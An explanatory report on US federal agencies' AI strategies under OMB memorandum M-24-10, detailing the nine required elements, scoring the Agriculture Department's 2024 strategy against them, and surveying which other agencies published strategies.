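# US federal agency AI strategies under OMB memorandum M-24-10

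## What M-24-10 required agencies to publish, and by when

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10, required 24 large US federal departments and agencies to write and publish strategies for their own use of artificial intelligence (AI). Shalanda Young, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued it on March 28, 2024. OMB is the White House office that prepares the president's budget and sets management rules for the rest of the executive branch. The memorandum covered AI that agencies build, buy or use themselves, from fraud detection in benefit programs to medical diagnosis, but it did not regulate private companies.

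The 24 CFO Act agencies are named after the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. They are the 15 cabinet departments and nine other bodies, including NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Social Security Administration, as listed in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of how agencies carried out M-24-10.

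### Legal force

An OMB memorandum is binding within the executive branch. M-24-10 was based on two statutes and a presidential order. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum to agency heads about their agencies' use of AI, after publishing a draft for comment. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 expanded the required guidance to cover privacy, the protection of government data, and other topics. President Biden then ordered the guidance in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

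OMB published its draft on November 1, 2023 and received 208 written comments. One commenter questioned whether OMB could make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules. In its reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB cited the two statutes and its older authority to set binding policy on how agencies manage information and technology. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The statutes supporting M-24-10 remained, and the memorandum stood until OMB replaced it on April 3, 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

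Young wrote in a footnote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so someone who found a strategy missing could complain to the agency or to Congress but could not sue on the basis of M-24-10 alone. Some commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to that in advance because neither the statutes nor the executive order specified such consequences, and said it had other ways of overseeing agencies.

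### Strategy, compliance plan and inventory

M-24-10 required agencies to publish three kinds of document, and the same official, the Chief AI Officer, was responsible for all of them, including drafting the strategy. Every covered agency had to designate this officer within 60 days, by May 27, 2024. The memo covered nearly the whole executive branch, including independent regulators. At a CFO Act agency, the officer had to hold a senior executive rank or its equivalent, though an existing official could take on the role. Wang and colleagues found 80 publicly named Chief AI Officers as of October 20, 2024, and 71 of them also held another post, such as Chief Information Officer.

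Each CFO Act agency also had to convene an AI Governance Board by the same date. The agency's deputy head chairs it, the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair, and the full board meets at least twice a year. Its members come from the offices that AI projects depend on or affect, including IT, privacy, civil rights, procurement, budget and legal.

| Document | Who had to publish it | Intended readers | Deadline | Content |
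|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | The 24 CFO Act agencies | The public, through the agency's website | 365 days: March 28, 2025 | How the agency will remove barriers to responsible AI use and raise its AI maturity |
| Compliance plan | Every covered agency, unless it declared in writing that it neither used nor expected to use covered AI | OMB and the public | 180 days: September 24, 2024, then every two years until 2036 | How the agency will meet the requirements of M-24-10 |
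| AI use case inventory | Every covered agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence community | OMB, with a public version online | At least once a year | Each individual use of AI |

Agencies had 365 days from March 28, 2024 to publish their AI strategies, which made the deadline March 28, 2025. Wang and colleagues give the same date.

The compliance plan has the firmest legal basis of these documents apart from the inventory, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The AI in Government Act requires agencies to post a compliance plan within 180 days of OMB's memorandum. When commenters asked OMB to keep plans, inventories and strategies private because hostile actors might exploit them, OMB replied that the statute required the plans to be public. For the strategies, it pointed to agencies' existing procedures for withholding sensitive material. Section 4(a) of M-24-10, which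 covers the strategies, cites no statute as the source of the duty to write one.

Compliance plans and strategies overlap in subject. OMB gave agencies a template for the plans, which Wang and colleagues reconstructed from phrases that recurred across the published documents. One of its 18 items covered barriers to the responsible use of AI, which is also the strategies' main topic, and 28 of the 42 plans they studied identified such barriers. No item covered the strategy itself, so a section on barriers in a compliance plan doesn't show that the agency had written a strategy.

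The State Department's papers show how the confusion can arise. *Department of State Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Graviss, 2024) has a section headed "AI Strategy" that summarizes four goals from a separate document. The department released that document in October 2023, five months before OMB settled what a strategy had to contain. Young let agencies keep existing officers and governance bodies if they met the new rules, but made no such allowance for existing strategies.

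The inventory's main use to the public is to show which systems carry the most risk. From 2024 agencies had to mark two categories of AI in it. Rights-impacting AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person or organization, for instance on their civil rights, their access to housing or credit, or their government benefits. Safety-impacting AI produces an action, or a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. By December 1, 2024, agencies had to follow minimum practices for both categories, including an impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions, review by someone who had not built the system, and continued monitoring. Agencies using rights-impacting AI had further duties, such as telling people when AI had contributed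 to a decision against them.

### The nine required elements

Section 4(a) called for a strategy "for identifying and removing barriers to the responsible use of AI" and for improving AI maturity across the agency. The strategy had to include nine things. OMB published no scoring criteria, so readers have to judge whether a strategy meets each requirement from the memo's wording.

1. Main uses. The strategy has to identify the current and planned uses of AI that matter most to the agency's mission or services. A bare link to the inventory would fall short, because an inventory does not rank its entries by importance.

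2. Maturity assessment and goals. Young defined AI maturity as an organization's capacity to adopt AI successfully and responsibly, manage its risks and comply with federal law and policy. A reader should find a statement of where the agency stands now and another of where it wants to be. M-24-10 has no scale for this, so each agency could choose its own, and two agencies' ratings need not be comparable. Some commenters had wanted OMB to avoid the language of maturity altogether, since they thought it pushed agencies towards AI when other tools might do. OMB kept it, noting that agencies still had to judge from evidence whether AI suited a task.

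3. Governance. This covers the work of the Chief AI Officer and the AI Governance Board, and also improvements to the inventory. The last part is easy to miss. An agency that merely mentions its inventory has not said how it will make it better.

4. Infrastructure. The agency needs a plan for the systems that AI projects run on, and Young spelled these out: data, computing, development, testing, cybersecurity compliance, deployment and continuous monitoring. A description of equipment the agency already owns would be background to such a plan, not the plan itself.

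5. Research capacity. Here the strategy must explain how the agency will give its researchers enough AI tools and capacity, in line with the research priorities set by OMB and the White House science office, the National AI R&D Strategic Plan and the agency's own research plans. A general promise to innovate would not do. Young made no exception for agencies that carry out little research.

6. Risk management. A reader should find processes, and the infrastructure to support them, for managing "risks from the use of AI". M-24-10 defines that phrase narrowly. It means the risk that a decision made with AI turns out to be, for example, ineffective, unsafe, unfair or unlawful. It leaves out risks to the privacy and security of the data that go into a model, so a chapter on cybersecurity alone would not meet this element.

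7. Workforce. Four things belong here: an assessment of present staff, a projection of future needs, a plan to recruit, train and keep AI practitioners, and a plan to give basic AI knowledge to other employees involved with it. The assessment has to reach beyond data scientists, because M-24-10 counts contracting officials, attorneys and human resources specialists among "AI-enabling" roles when their work matters to the outcome.

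8. Diverse perspectives, equity and civil rights. The agency must plan to bring in diverse views throughout the development or purchase of AI. It must also say how it will determine whether a particular use meets its equity goals and civil rights commitments, which means a method of checking and not only a statement of values. OMB added this element after many commenters asked for more weight on equity.

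9. Investment priorities. The wording asks for "specific, prioritized areas" of future investment, with use of the annual budget process where appropriate. An unranked wish list fails on its face, though an agency could pass without giving dollar amounts. Even linking AI to the budget was unusual at the time: Wang and colleagues found that 65 percent of agencies had not specifically requested money for AI initiatives in their budget justifications for fiscal year 2025.

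The second and seventh elements are probably the hardest to satisfy with general language because both require the agency to describe its current condition, and an honest description may be embarrassing to publish.

### Barriers and exceptions

Section 4(b) names four areas in which agencies should remove barriers. For IT infrastructure, M-24-10 recommends access to high-performance computing where a project needs it, and to the software tools and open-source libraries that developers use. For data, it recommends that agencies be able to share, curate and govern their data for use in AI, and check it for quality, representativeness and bias.

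The third area is cybersecurity authorization. Before a federal IT system goes into service, an official must issue an Authorization to Operate, a formal judgment that the system's security risks are acceptable. M-24-10 encouraged agencies to adapt this process to AI, to make more use of continuous authorization, which relies on ongoing monitoring, and to prioritize generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Generative AI is also the fourth area. Agencies should assess where it could help them and set up safeguards for its use.

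Section 4(b) is advisory, since it uses "should" where section 4(a) uses "must". The nine elements still cover most of it, because the fourth includes computing, data and cybersecurity compliance. None of the nine mentions generative AI, so an agency could arguably have met them all without discussing the technology that had done most to bring AI into ordinary offices. The four areas in section 4(b) don't include lack of money, although Wang and colleagues found resource constraints among the most common barriers in the compliance plans. The Commerce Department, for example, described AI governance as "broadly unfunded".

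In a footnote to the first element, Young excused the Defense Department and the intelligence community from "this requirement", which could mean either the list of main uses or the whole strategy. The narrower reading fits better, because the footnote is attached only to the first element and cites, among other provisions, the law exempting the Defense Department from listing its individual uses of AI. The table of deadlines at the end of M-24-10 also uses asterisks to mark duties with defense or intelligence exceptions, and the row for strategies has none. On this reading, the Defense Department still had to publish a strategy but could leave out its main uses.

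Any agency could omit information that the Freedom of Information Act protects from release, such as classified material. M-24-10 did not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system.

### Gaps in the requirement

OMB promised templates for the compliance plans and detailed instructions for the inventories, but for the strategies it offered only a general commitment that an interagency council would promote shared templates and formats. M-24-10 also set no minimum length or common measures of progress for the strategies, so agencies had only the nine elements to guide them on how much detail to include.

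M-24-10 required agencies to submit their compliance plans and inventories to OMB, but they only had to post their strategies on their own websites. A strategy did not need a review by OMB or a vote by the agency's AI Governance Board. The memorandum also set no schedule for updating strategies, so they could become outdated, while agencies had to update their compliance plans every two years. The strategies received little attention from the start. The White House fact sheet announcing the policy, *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024), covered inventories, Chief AI Officers and boards but not the strategies.

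OMB stated no penalty for an agency that missed the March deadline for its strategy or skipped several of the nine elements. By contrast, an agency had to stop using any rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI that did not follow the minimum practices by December 1, 2024, unless it had an extension or a waiver.

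## How the Agriculture Department wrote its strategy, and whether it met the requirements

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published its strategy at least eleven weeks before the March 2025 deadline. An appendix describes how the department drafted it, which makes the strategy useful for seeing what section 4(a) produced in practice. USDA is more a federation of agencies than a single agency. It groups them into eight "mission areas", each under its own under secretary, and their work ranges from food aid and meat inspection to the national forests.

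The exact publication date of USDA's *Fiscal Year 2025–2026 AI Strategy* is uncertain. The document is marked "Issued November 2024", but the earliest known dated notice from outside the department, *USDA Unveils Comprehensive AI Strategy to Revolutionize Agriculture* (Werner, 2025), was posted on January 9, 2025. The strategy was therefore public by that day, while Thomas Vilsack, who signed its foreword, was still Secretary of Agriculture.

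### How USDA drafted it

USDA began work on its strategy before OMB had finished M-24-10. On March 19, 2024, nine days before the memorandum came out, USDA's deputy chief data officer, Fredy Diaz, said at a webinar that the strategy was in its "early stages", according to MeriTalk's *USDA Sees AI Strategy Release in Coming Months*. Staff were already running surveys and interviews. Diaz also said that the strategy would cover how USDA was preparing its workforce and leaders, as well as technology choices, according to GovCIO Media's *USDA to Release AI Strategy in Upcoming Months*. The finished strategy has more objectives under its workforce goal than under any other.

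USDA lists five steps in the drafting. Staff reviewed other agencies' AI strategies, then checked their plans against M-24-10, recent executive orders and the department's existing strategies. A maturity survey then drew 110 responses from employees involved with AI. More than 210 people from every mission area and 13 central offices attended workshops, where they discussed the current state of AI at USDA and the state they wanted. Finally, a task force of 57 people drafted and reviewed the goals and objectives. Its members came from the mission areas and from fields such as data, procurement, law and civil rights. The steps probably overlapped, because Diaz spoke of surveys before M-24-10 was issued.

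The survey followed the AI Maturity Model published by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. A maturity model splits an organization's capacity into areas so that people can judge each one separately. MITRE has six, which it calls pillars, and their names appear in a list by Alvares (2024), in *USDA Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-24-10*. Christopher Alvares was USDA's Chief AI Officer and also its chief data officer. The pillars are:

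- ethical, equitable and responsible use, which concerns safeguards;
- strategy and resources, or direction and the means to follow it;
- organization, which concerns people and structures;
- technology enablers, such as computing and tools;
- data;
- performance and application, or how the organization uses AI and with what results.

USDA's five goals closely follow these pillars, except that no goal is devoted to performance and application. This may help explain why the strategy has so few measures of success.

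The published findings of the survey and workshops are about a paragraph long. Employees were very interested in AI, and there was "some current use" of it. They wanted a shared governance framework and a common training curriculum. They also thought USDA should first understand its options for tools, hire skilled people and deal with doubts about data quality.

### Five barriers and five goals

In the September 2024 compliance plan, Alvares named five barriers to responsible AI use and said the coming strategy would focus on removing them. The table lists the goals and their 16 objectives beside the barriers they address.

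| Goal | Objectives | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance and leadership | 1.1 Strengthen governance and define roles; 1.2 match oversight to each use of AI; 1.3 work with governments, universities and companies | Difficulty reviewing commercial software |
| 2. Workforce readiness | 2.1 Keep human expertise central; 2.2 recruit and retain AI specialists; 2.3 offer training at all levels; 2.4 include AI in workforce planning | Too little AI skill |
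| 3. Infrastructure and tools | 3.1 Expand shared tools, including the AI Lab; 3.2 set infrastructure standards; 3.3 favor investments with lasting support and funding | No shared test environment; lack of money |
| 4. Data readiness and access | 4.1 Improve data management; 4.2 open up data internally while protecting it; 4.3 secure data rights and quality when buying AI | Poor data readiness |
| 5. Ethical, equitable and responsible use | 5.1 Put risk frameworks and human oversight in place; 5.2 monitor vendors' use of AI; 5.3 collect feedback from the people affected | Difficulty reviewing commercial software |

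The plan for a test environment is the most concrete. In 2024 USDA had launched an AI Lab, a shared cloud environment where staff could build prototypes and exchange code. Under objective 3.1, the lab would be a hub, with "Innovation Incubators" in the mission areas as its spokes. Everyone would have access to the central tools, and mission areas could build their own if they needed something different. A year later, *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Alvares, 2025) described the lab as in its "early adoption phase".

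Commercial software was a harder problem because vendors were adding generative AI to their products faster than USDA could check them. Alvares wrote in 2024 that the department lacked the resources to review terms of service, test a product's limits or find out which underlying model it used. The strategy's main remedy was standard contract language that would hold vendors to USDA's AI policies and define who owned the data and how vendors could use it. USDA also planned to work with vendors so that they disclosed generative AI in their products, including in future updates. It would create a review process for commercial products and keep a list of approved tools that any office could use without seeking approval again. Alvares reported in October 2025 that USDA had developed the review process, but repeated nearly the same list of difficulties.

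To address the skills gap, USDA planned basic AI training for all employees and more AI content in its nine-month data science program, which had grown to over 150 participants. It would recruit through internships, hackathons with universities and a federal authority that speeds up the hiring of AI specialists. Each mission area would get an assistant chief AI officer to apply department-wide policy to its programs. By October 2025, the existing assistant chief data officers were doing that job as well as their own.

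USDA's data problem predated the AI boom, and the department was still carrying out part of the Evidence Act, a 2018 law on how agencies manage and use data. Under goal 4, USDA planned to document more of its data in a central catalog, record where selected data came from and how it had changed, and keep sensitive data out of public AI models.

The strategy offered least on funding. Alvares had warned that a lack of dedicated funding increased the risk of improper deployments. USDA responded with plans to share costs between offices and to require maintenance and training plans for new tools. Neither brings in new money, which a strategy cannot do. The chief information officer's office received $91 million in both fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and USDA requested the same amount for 2026, according to its budget notes. That office handles AI policy, but the figure covers much more than AI.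 USDA carried out a department-wide assessment of its AI programs and funding in September 2025, ten months after the date on the strategy.

Goal 5 also covers two ways of finding faults in AI systems. In a "bias bounty", users look for and report errors or bias in a model. USDA committed only to "explore" this idea. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to get around a system's safeguards. USDA already had a red team helping with generative AI projects and planned to recruit more internal testers. Alvares later wrote that the red team's volunteers had found many problems, some major, that ordinary IT testing had missed.

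### Scoring the strategy against M-24-10

In the scores below, "met" means the strategy covers each part of the element, even if only in general terms. "Partly met" means it covers some parts and omits or postpones others. "Not met" means the core of the element is missing.

| Element | Score | Deciding passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Main uses | Partly met | The introduction names four kinds of use where USDA expects AI to have an "outsized impact", including image analysis and prediction. A box on the inventory gives three current examples, unranked. |
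| 2. Maturity assessment and goals | Partly met | Appendix 2 describes the survey and summarizes employees' priorities. It has no rating and no target. |
| 3. Governance | Met | Objective 1.1 strengthens the Chief AI Officer and the AI Council, USDA's governance board. Objective 1.2 adds a common way to track research uses alongside the public inventory. |
| 4. Infrastructure | Partly met | Objectives 3.1 and 3.2 cover computing, development and testing, but 3.1 leaves the mapping of needs to a later roadmap. No action covers security authorization for AI systems. |
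| 5. Research capacity | Partly met | Goal 3 includes supercomputers for USDA scientists and a research role for the AI Lab. The strategy has no reference to the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. |
| 6. Risk management | Met | Objective 5.1 builds the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into USDA's governance. Objective 5.3 adds testing and feedback. |
| 7. Workforce | Partly met | Goal 2 has a full plan for hiring and training. It has no staff count or forecast, and objective 2.2 still calls for a way to identify who has AI expertise. |
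| 8. Diverse perspectives, equity and civil rights | Partly met | The AI Council includes civil rights and diversity officials, and objective 5.1 promises attention to bias. No passage explains how to decide whether a particular use meets civil rights commitments. |
| 9. Investment priorities | Not met | Objective 3.3 gives criteria for choosing investments. It has no ranked areas and no plan for using the annual budget process. |

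In total, the strategy meets two elements, partly meets six and does not meet one. Some of these ratings are debatable. Maturity could be rated as not met, since "some current use of AI" is barely an assessment. Investment could be rated as partly met, because USDA calls its workforce its "primary commitment" in AI and promises to prioritize spending on it. However, the strategy does not make clear whether the AI Lab or the data catalog has higher priority for funding.

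The *Department of Agriculture Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, issued on December 16, 2024, gives far more detail about individual systems than the strategy, but it does not count towards the score for main uses because it is a separate document.

The department's plan met the governance requirement, but its governance board may not have included the legal officials M-24-10 required. The 2024 compliance plan lists 19 voting members, none from the general counsel's office, though a lawyer may have attended without a vote.

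The strategy contains no maturity ratings or targets, no count of AI staff, no budget figures and no deadlines for individual actions. Its time frame is the two fiscal years in its title. In the compliance plan, Alvares reported that the department would have eight fellows from the US Digital Corps, a federal program for early-career technologists, in fiscal year 2025, up from two the year before. He also counted more than 30 interns. The strategy mentions both programs but omits these figures.

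USDA left much of the detail for later. In the conclusion, it said it would turn the goals into an implementation roadmap "in the coming months", and that the mission areas would write their own strategies or roadmaps. It promised to share its progress but not to publish the roadmap. Several of the actions also call for more planning. Objective 2.4, for instance, calls for measures of progress in hiring and training but proposes none. USDA's *AI Strategy* (2025) replaced the document in September 2025, so any roadmap had less than a year to take effect.

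### Was a short, general strategy the right choice?

There are good reasons to keep a strategy like this general. A department that both inspects meat and fights forest fires can't easily set one timetable for everything, and USDA expected its mission areas to fill in the details. The technology was also changing so quickly that a two-year list of tools might have become outdated. M-24-10 did not require dates or dollar amounts, and agencies could include them in the compliance plans and inventories they were already publishing.

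Workforce numbers might have gone out of date even sooner. Between mid-January and mid-June 2025, 20,300 of USDA's roughly 110,300 employees left, according to American Ag Network's *USDA Workforce Fell by More Than 20,000 Employees in 2025*. A staffing forecast from November 2024 would have been badly wrong by the summer. But there was still good reason to publish a count of AI specialists, because a count from before the departures would have shown how many of them USDA had lost.

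The omission of maturity ratings is harder to defend. USDA had already done the survey, so publishing a rating for each pillar would have taken little extra work. Employees might answer less frankly if they expect the results to become public, but department-wide averages would not identify anyone. Without published baseline ratings, nobody outside USDA can tell whether its AI maturity improved over the two years.

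The USDA Office of Inspector General, in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), examined the 82 operational AI uses in the department's 2024 inventory. It found that 73 had gone into operation without an Authorization to Operate, which USDA rules had required for all its IT systems since 2014. Two of the other nine lacked required documentation. The inspectors also picked eight uses that looked likely to be high-impact and found that USDA had not performed or documented the required reviews. They could not confirm that the inventory was complete, because it relied entirely on employees reporting their own systems.

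The inspectors judged USDA mainly against M-25-21 and department regulations, so their findings do not assess the strategy itself. The findings are still relevant to governance and risk management, the two elements on which the strategy scores best. USDA had a plan for both, but by March 2026 it had still not put basic controls in place. The inspectors said this was because the department had prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance.

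Under objective 1.1 of the strategy, USDA promised to update its internal AI guidance but gave no date. The compliance plan was more specific. In it, Alvares wrote that USDA would work on a department-wide AI regulation in fiscal year 2025 to replace interim guidance on generative AI from 2023. In October 2025, Alvares reported a draft and expected to publish it that fall. But in May 2026, the USDA Office of Inspector General found that USDA had no generative AI policy and had not updated its other policies for AI. USDA then agreed to review its IT policies and draft any needed changes by December 31, 2026. This history suggests that deadlines in the strategy would not have been enough to get the policy finished on time. The dates in the compliance plans did let outsiders see that the regulation was late, which they could not have learned from the strategy alone.

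## Which other agencies published strategies, and how they were received

USDA is the only one of the 24 CFO Act agencies confirmed to have published a strategy written for M-24-10 before OMB replaced the memorandum on April 3, 2025. Other agencies may have done so too, but nobody seems to have made a full count. Agencies did not have to send their strategies to OMB, so an agency could publish one online without it being recorded centrally.

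### Finding the strategies

The best snapshot of published agency strategies is a collection of more than 250 federal AI documents from ACLU of Massachusetts (2025), the state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The group posted the copies on January 13, 2025, a week before President Trump's inauguration, because it feared the originals might disappear under the new administration. USDA's is the only document in the collection labeled as an agency's AI strategy. The closest other document is a 2024 AI roadmap from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

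The archive includes compliance plans from only 21 of the 24 CFO Act agencies, although Wang and colleagues found that all 24 had posted one by October 2024. It also lacks the State Department's 2023 strategy, and it ends more than ten weeks before the strategies were due. By that deadline, a new president had ordered a revision of M-24-10, which gave agencies that were still drafting a good reason to hold their strategies back.

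Even the compliance plans were hard to count. FedScoop, a trade news site, found 22 in the days after the September deadline (*U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo*, 2024). When its reporter asked OMB how many agencies had met the deadline, OMB referred the reporter to the agencies' websites. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, found 31 in November, though Wang and colleagues had already found 42 by October 20. A count of strategies based on web searches would be at least as uncertain.

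Several agencies had AI plans before M-24-10. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government, dates the Justice Department's strategy to December 2020 in a table of agency AI strategies. The table doesn't reliably show which agencies met the March 2025 deadline, because it can leave out earlier versions. For USDA, it lists only the September 2025 strategy.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian nuclear power. Its *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027. The plan's first goal is to prepare the commission for regulatory decisions about AI in nuclear applications, which concerns the industry's AI rather than the agency's own AI, the subject of M-24-10.

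The earliest known strategies from the Treasury and Energy departments came after M-25-21 replaced M-24-10. Treasury's strategy, *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Malik, 2025), dates from September 2025, and the Department of Energy (2025) posted its own on October 1.

| Agency | Closest known document from before April 3, 2025 | Written for M-24-10? |
|---|---|---|
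| Agriculture | AI strategy, dated November 2024 | Yes |
| Health and Human Services | Strategic plan for AI, January 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Homeland Security | AI roadmap, 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| State | Enterprise AI Strategy, October 2023 | No, it came earlier |
| Justice | AI strategy, December 2020 | No, it came earlier |
| NRC | Plan for regulating AI in nuclear applications, fiscal years 2023–2027 | No, it came earlier |
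| Treasury; Energy | No M-24-10 strategy confirmed | |
| Commerce; Defense; Education; Housing and Urban Development; Interior; Labor; Transportation; Veterans Affairs; Environmental Protection Agency; General Services Administration; NASA; National Science Foundation; Office of Personnel Management; Small Business Administration; Social Security Administration; US Agency for International Development | No M-24-10 strategy confirmed | |

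The evidence for the last row is the weakest because it comes mainly from the January 2025 archive. Some of those 16 agencies may have had older AI plans or published a strategy that has since gone offline.

### What agencies had promised

Agencies could say in their compliance plans of September 2024 when their strategies would appear. OMB's template for the plans probably had a heading for the strategy, although Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of it has no such item. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Details Help to Agencies in Publishing AI Compliance Plans*, the template had 12 subsections. The *NRC AI Compliance Plan* (2024) also has 12, including one headed "AI Strategy", and the State Department's plan has the same heading in the same place.

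The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that it was working with the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, on the maturity assessment that M-24-10 required, and that the results would inform its "AI strategic planning". It gave no date for publishing a strategy. The commission described several barriers: it needed dedicated staff and money, commercial AI tools reached the government late because of stricter security rules, and employees felt "trepidation" as well as interest.

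*NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's progress by year. The 2024 entry is a plan to put a strategy framework in place, along with an initial governance structure. The NRC published its AI Strategic Plan on September 29, 2025, six months after the deadline in M-24-10.

At the State Department, Graviss pointed to the 2023 strategy and promised no new one. The 2023 strategy had four goals: secure infrastructure, a culture that embraces AI, responsible use, and innovation. Some of what section 4(a) required appears in the compliance plan instead. There, Graviss identified a shortage of approved AI tools and the lack of a shared code library as barriers, and planned an "AI Marketplace" where offices could get approved tools quickly. He also specified the pay grades at which the department needed data scientists and analysts. The two documents together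 come closer to meeting the requirement than the strategy alone, but a reader would have to combine them.

The Department of Justice's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) has no strategy section and doesn't mention a coming strategy. The department was mapping its technical capacity, which could have supplied the workforce assessment that a strategy needed. It offered little on barriers beyond a commitment to seek money and hiring powers.

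### The Health and Human Services plan

The hardest document to classify is HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in January 2025, inside the window for M-24-10 strategies, and it runs to more than 190 pages. HHS set four goals:

- encourage innovation in health AI and its adoption;
- promote trustworthy development and ethical, responsible use;
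- widen access to AI technologies and resources;
- build workforces and organizational cultures that can use AI safely and effectively.

HHS applied these goals across seven domains. Five are parts of the health and human services sector: medical research and discovery; the development, safety and effectiveness of medical products; healthcare delivery; human services delivery; and public health. The other two, cybersecurity and internal operations, support those five. Each of the five sector chapters covers opportunities, trends, possible uses and risks, and ends with an action plan. HHS intended to act through regulation, guidance, grants, public education, and its own purchasing and operations.

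HHS most likely wrote the plan in response to Executive Order 14110. In the order, Biden told HHS to create an AI task force, which would then have a year to write a strategic plan for responsible AI in the health and human services sector. He listed research and discovery, drug and device safety, healthcare delivery and financing, and public health among the areas to cover, and the plan's domains follow that list closely. HHS also thanks its AI Task Force in the acknowledgments. However, HHS names neither the order nor M-24-10 where it explains the plan's purpose, so it is unclear whether HHS also meant the plan to serve as its section 4(a) strategy.

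M-24-10 did not require a freestanding document, so a chapter on HHS's own AI could in principle have covered all nine elements. HHS also uses AI in the work that the sector chapters describe. For instance, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was to use AI in public health. The 30-page chapter on medical research may also be relevant to the fifth element, research capacity, which USDA only partly met.

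The HHS plan's chapter on internal operations is only seven pages long. Its headings cover opportunities and risks, governance, internal process improvement, and workforce, but not a maturity assessment or investment priorities. The workforce section is about a page long. An action plan for hospitals and drug makers doesn't show whether HHS has the staff, data and computing power for its own projects. The plan is best treated as a sector strategy that includes a short, partial strategy for the department itself, so it does not add to the count of confirmed M-24-10 strategies.

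### Were the autumn 2025 strategies the first?

By autumn 2025, at least some accounts no longer mentioned the earlier requirement. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reported that agencies had to submit AI strategies "for the first time this year", and contrasted them with the compliance plans, which were in their second year.

This is defensible as a description of when the strategies were due, since the deadlines under M-24-10 and M-25-21 both fell in 2025, but it is wrong about when the requirement began. Young had required the strategies in March 2024, and the law firm Benesch listed the March 28, 2025 deadline in its summary of M-24-10. USDA had also published its strategy by January. Because the article was about documents written under M-25-21, a reader would probably conclude that the Trump administration had created the requirement.

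The statement may still be true of most agencies. If an agency published no strategy before April 2025, its autumn strategy was its first under either memorandum. FedScoop mentioned no earlier round of strategies, though it had followed the compliance plans closely in 2024. This is weak evidence that there were few, because its reporters may have overlooked a deadline that passed six days before OMB replaced the memorandum.

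### What the Stanford study can and cannot show

The January 2025 Stanford study is the broadest check on how agencies carried out M-24-10, but it assessed compliance plans, not strategies. Its data end on October 20, 2024, five months before the strategies were due. Wang and colleagues narrowed a government directory of 286 agencies and subagencies to 266, then looked for documents as a member of the public might, using agency websites, the government's AI.gov site and two search engines. They also read fiscal year 2025 budget requests and interviewed Chief AI Officers, who spoke anonymously.

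Large agencies were much more likely than small ones to have publicly named a chief AI officer. All 24 CFO Act agencies had done so, as had nine of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees, compared with 30 percent of all 266 agencies. Only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs. Of the 80 named officers, 45 had identifiable technology experience outside government, and fewer had worked specifically on AI.

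Most large agencies also published compliance plans. Nineteen of the 24 CFO Act agencies met the deadline, and the other five were a few weeks late. Six of the 11 other large agencies had posted either a plan or a declaration that they did not use AI, bringing the total to 30 of 35 large agencies, or 86 percent. By comparison, only 12 percent of the agencies covered by a 2019 executive order on AI had published the plans it required.

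Of the 42 agencies with compliance plans, 25 reported developing guidance on generative AI, but only 14 reported safeguards and only nine explained how those safeguards worked.

Agencies' budget requests for AI varied widely. Sixty agencies gave AI its own line in their requests. The Defense Department asked for $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer, while the average request at other agencies to support a Chief AI Officer's office was $270,000. Twenty agencies asked for staff to support the officer, and none except Defense requested more than nine positions.

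All 24 CFO Act agencies wrote a compliance plan, but that doesn't show that most also wrote a strategy, which had weaker legal backing and no template. The budget findings are more useful here, because an office with a few staff and a few hundred thousand dollars would have struggled to assess a whole department's workforce or rank its AI investments, especially while it was also preparing an inventory and putting the minimum practices in place. After interviewing the officers, Wang and colleagues warned of "compliance theater", in which following the rules on paper displaces real leadership. If they are right, even a complete set of strategies might have changed little.

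### Reception

The strategies drew very little public comment. No health, civil liberties or technology group is known to have assessed USDA's strategy or the HHS plan in detail. MeriTalk's year-end review (2024) covered the new Chief AI Officers, the hiring of AI experts at DHS and the growth in reported federal AI uses from 757 to more than 1,700, but did not discuss any agency strategy under M-24-10.

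Critics focused on the documents that dealt with risk. Tobin-Miyaji, a law fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, reviewed 31 compliance plans in November 2024. She welcomed the wide adoption of NIST's risk framework but otherwise found the plans vague and too dependent on links to other policies. The DHS plan, for example, was 13 pages but referred readers to another 41 pages of documents, including the AI roadmap. The Energy Department's section on minimum practices mostly restated the requirement. She also thought agencies were more interested in hiring people to build AI than to oversee it.

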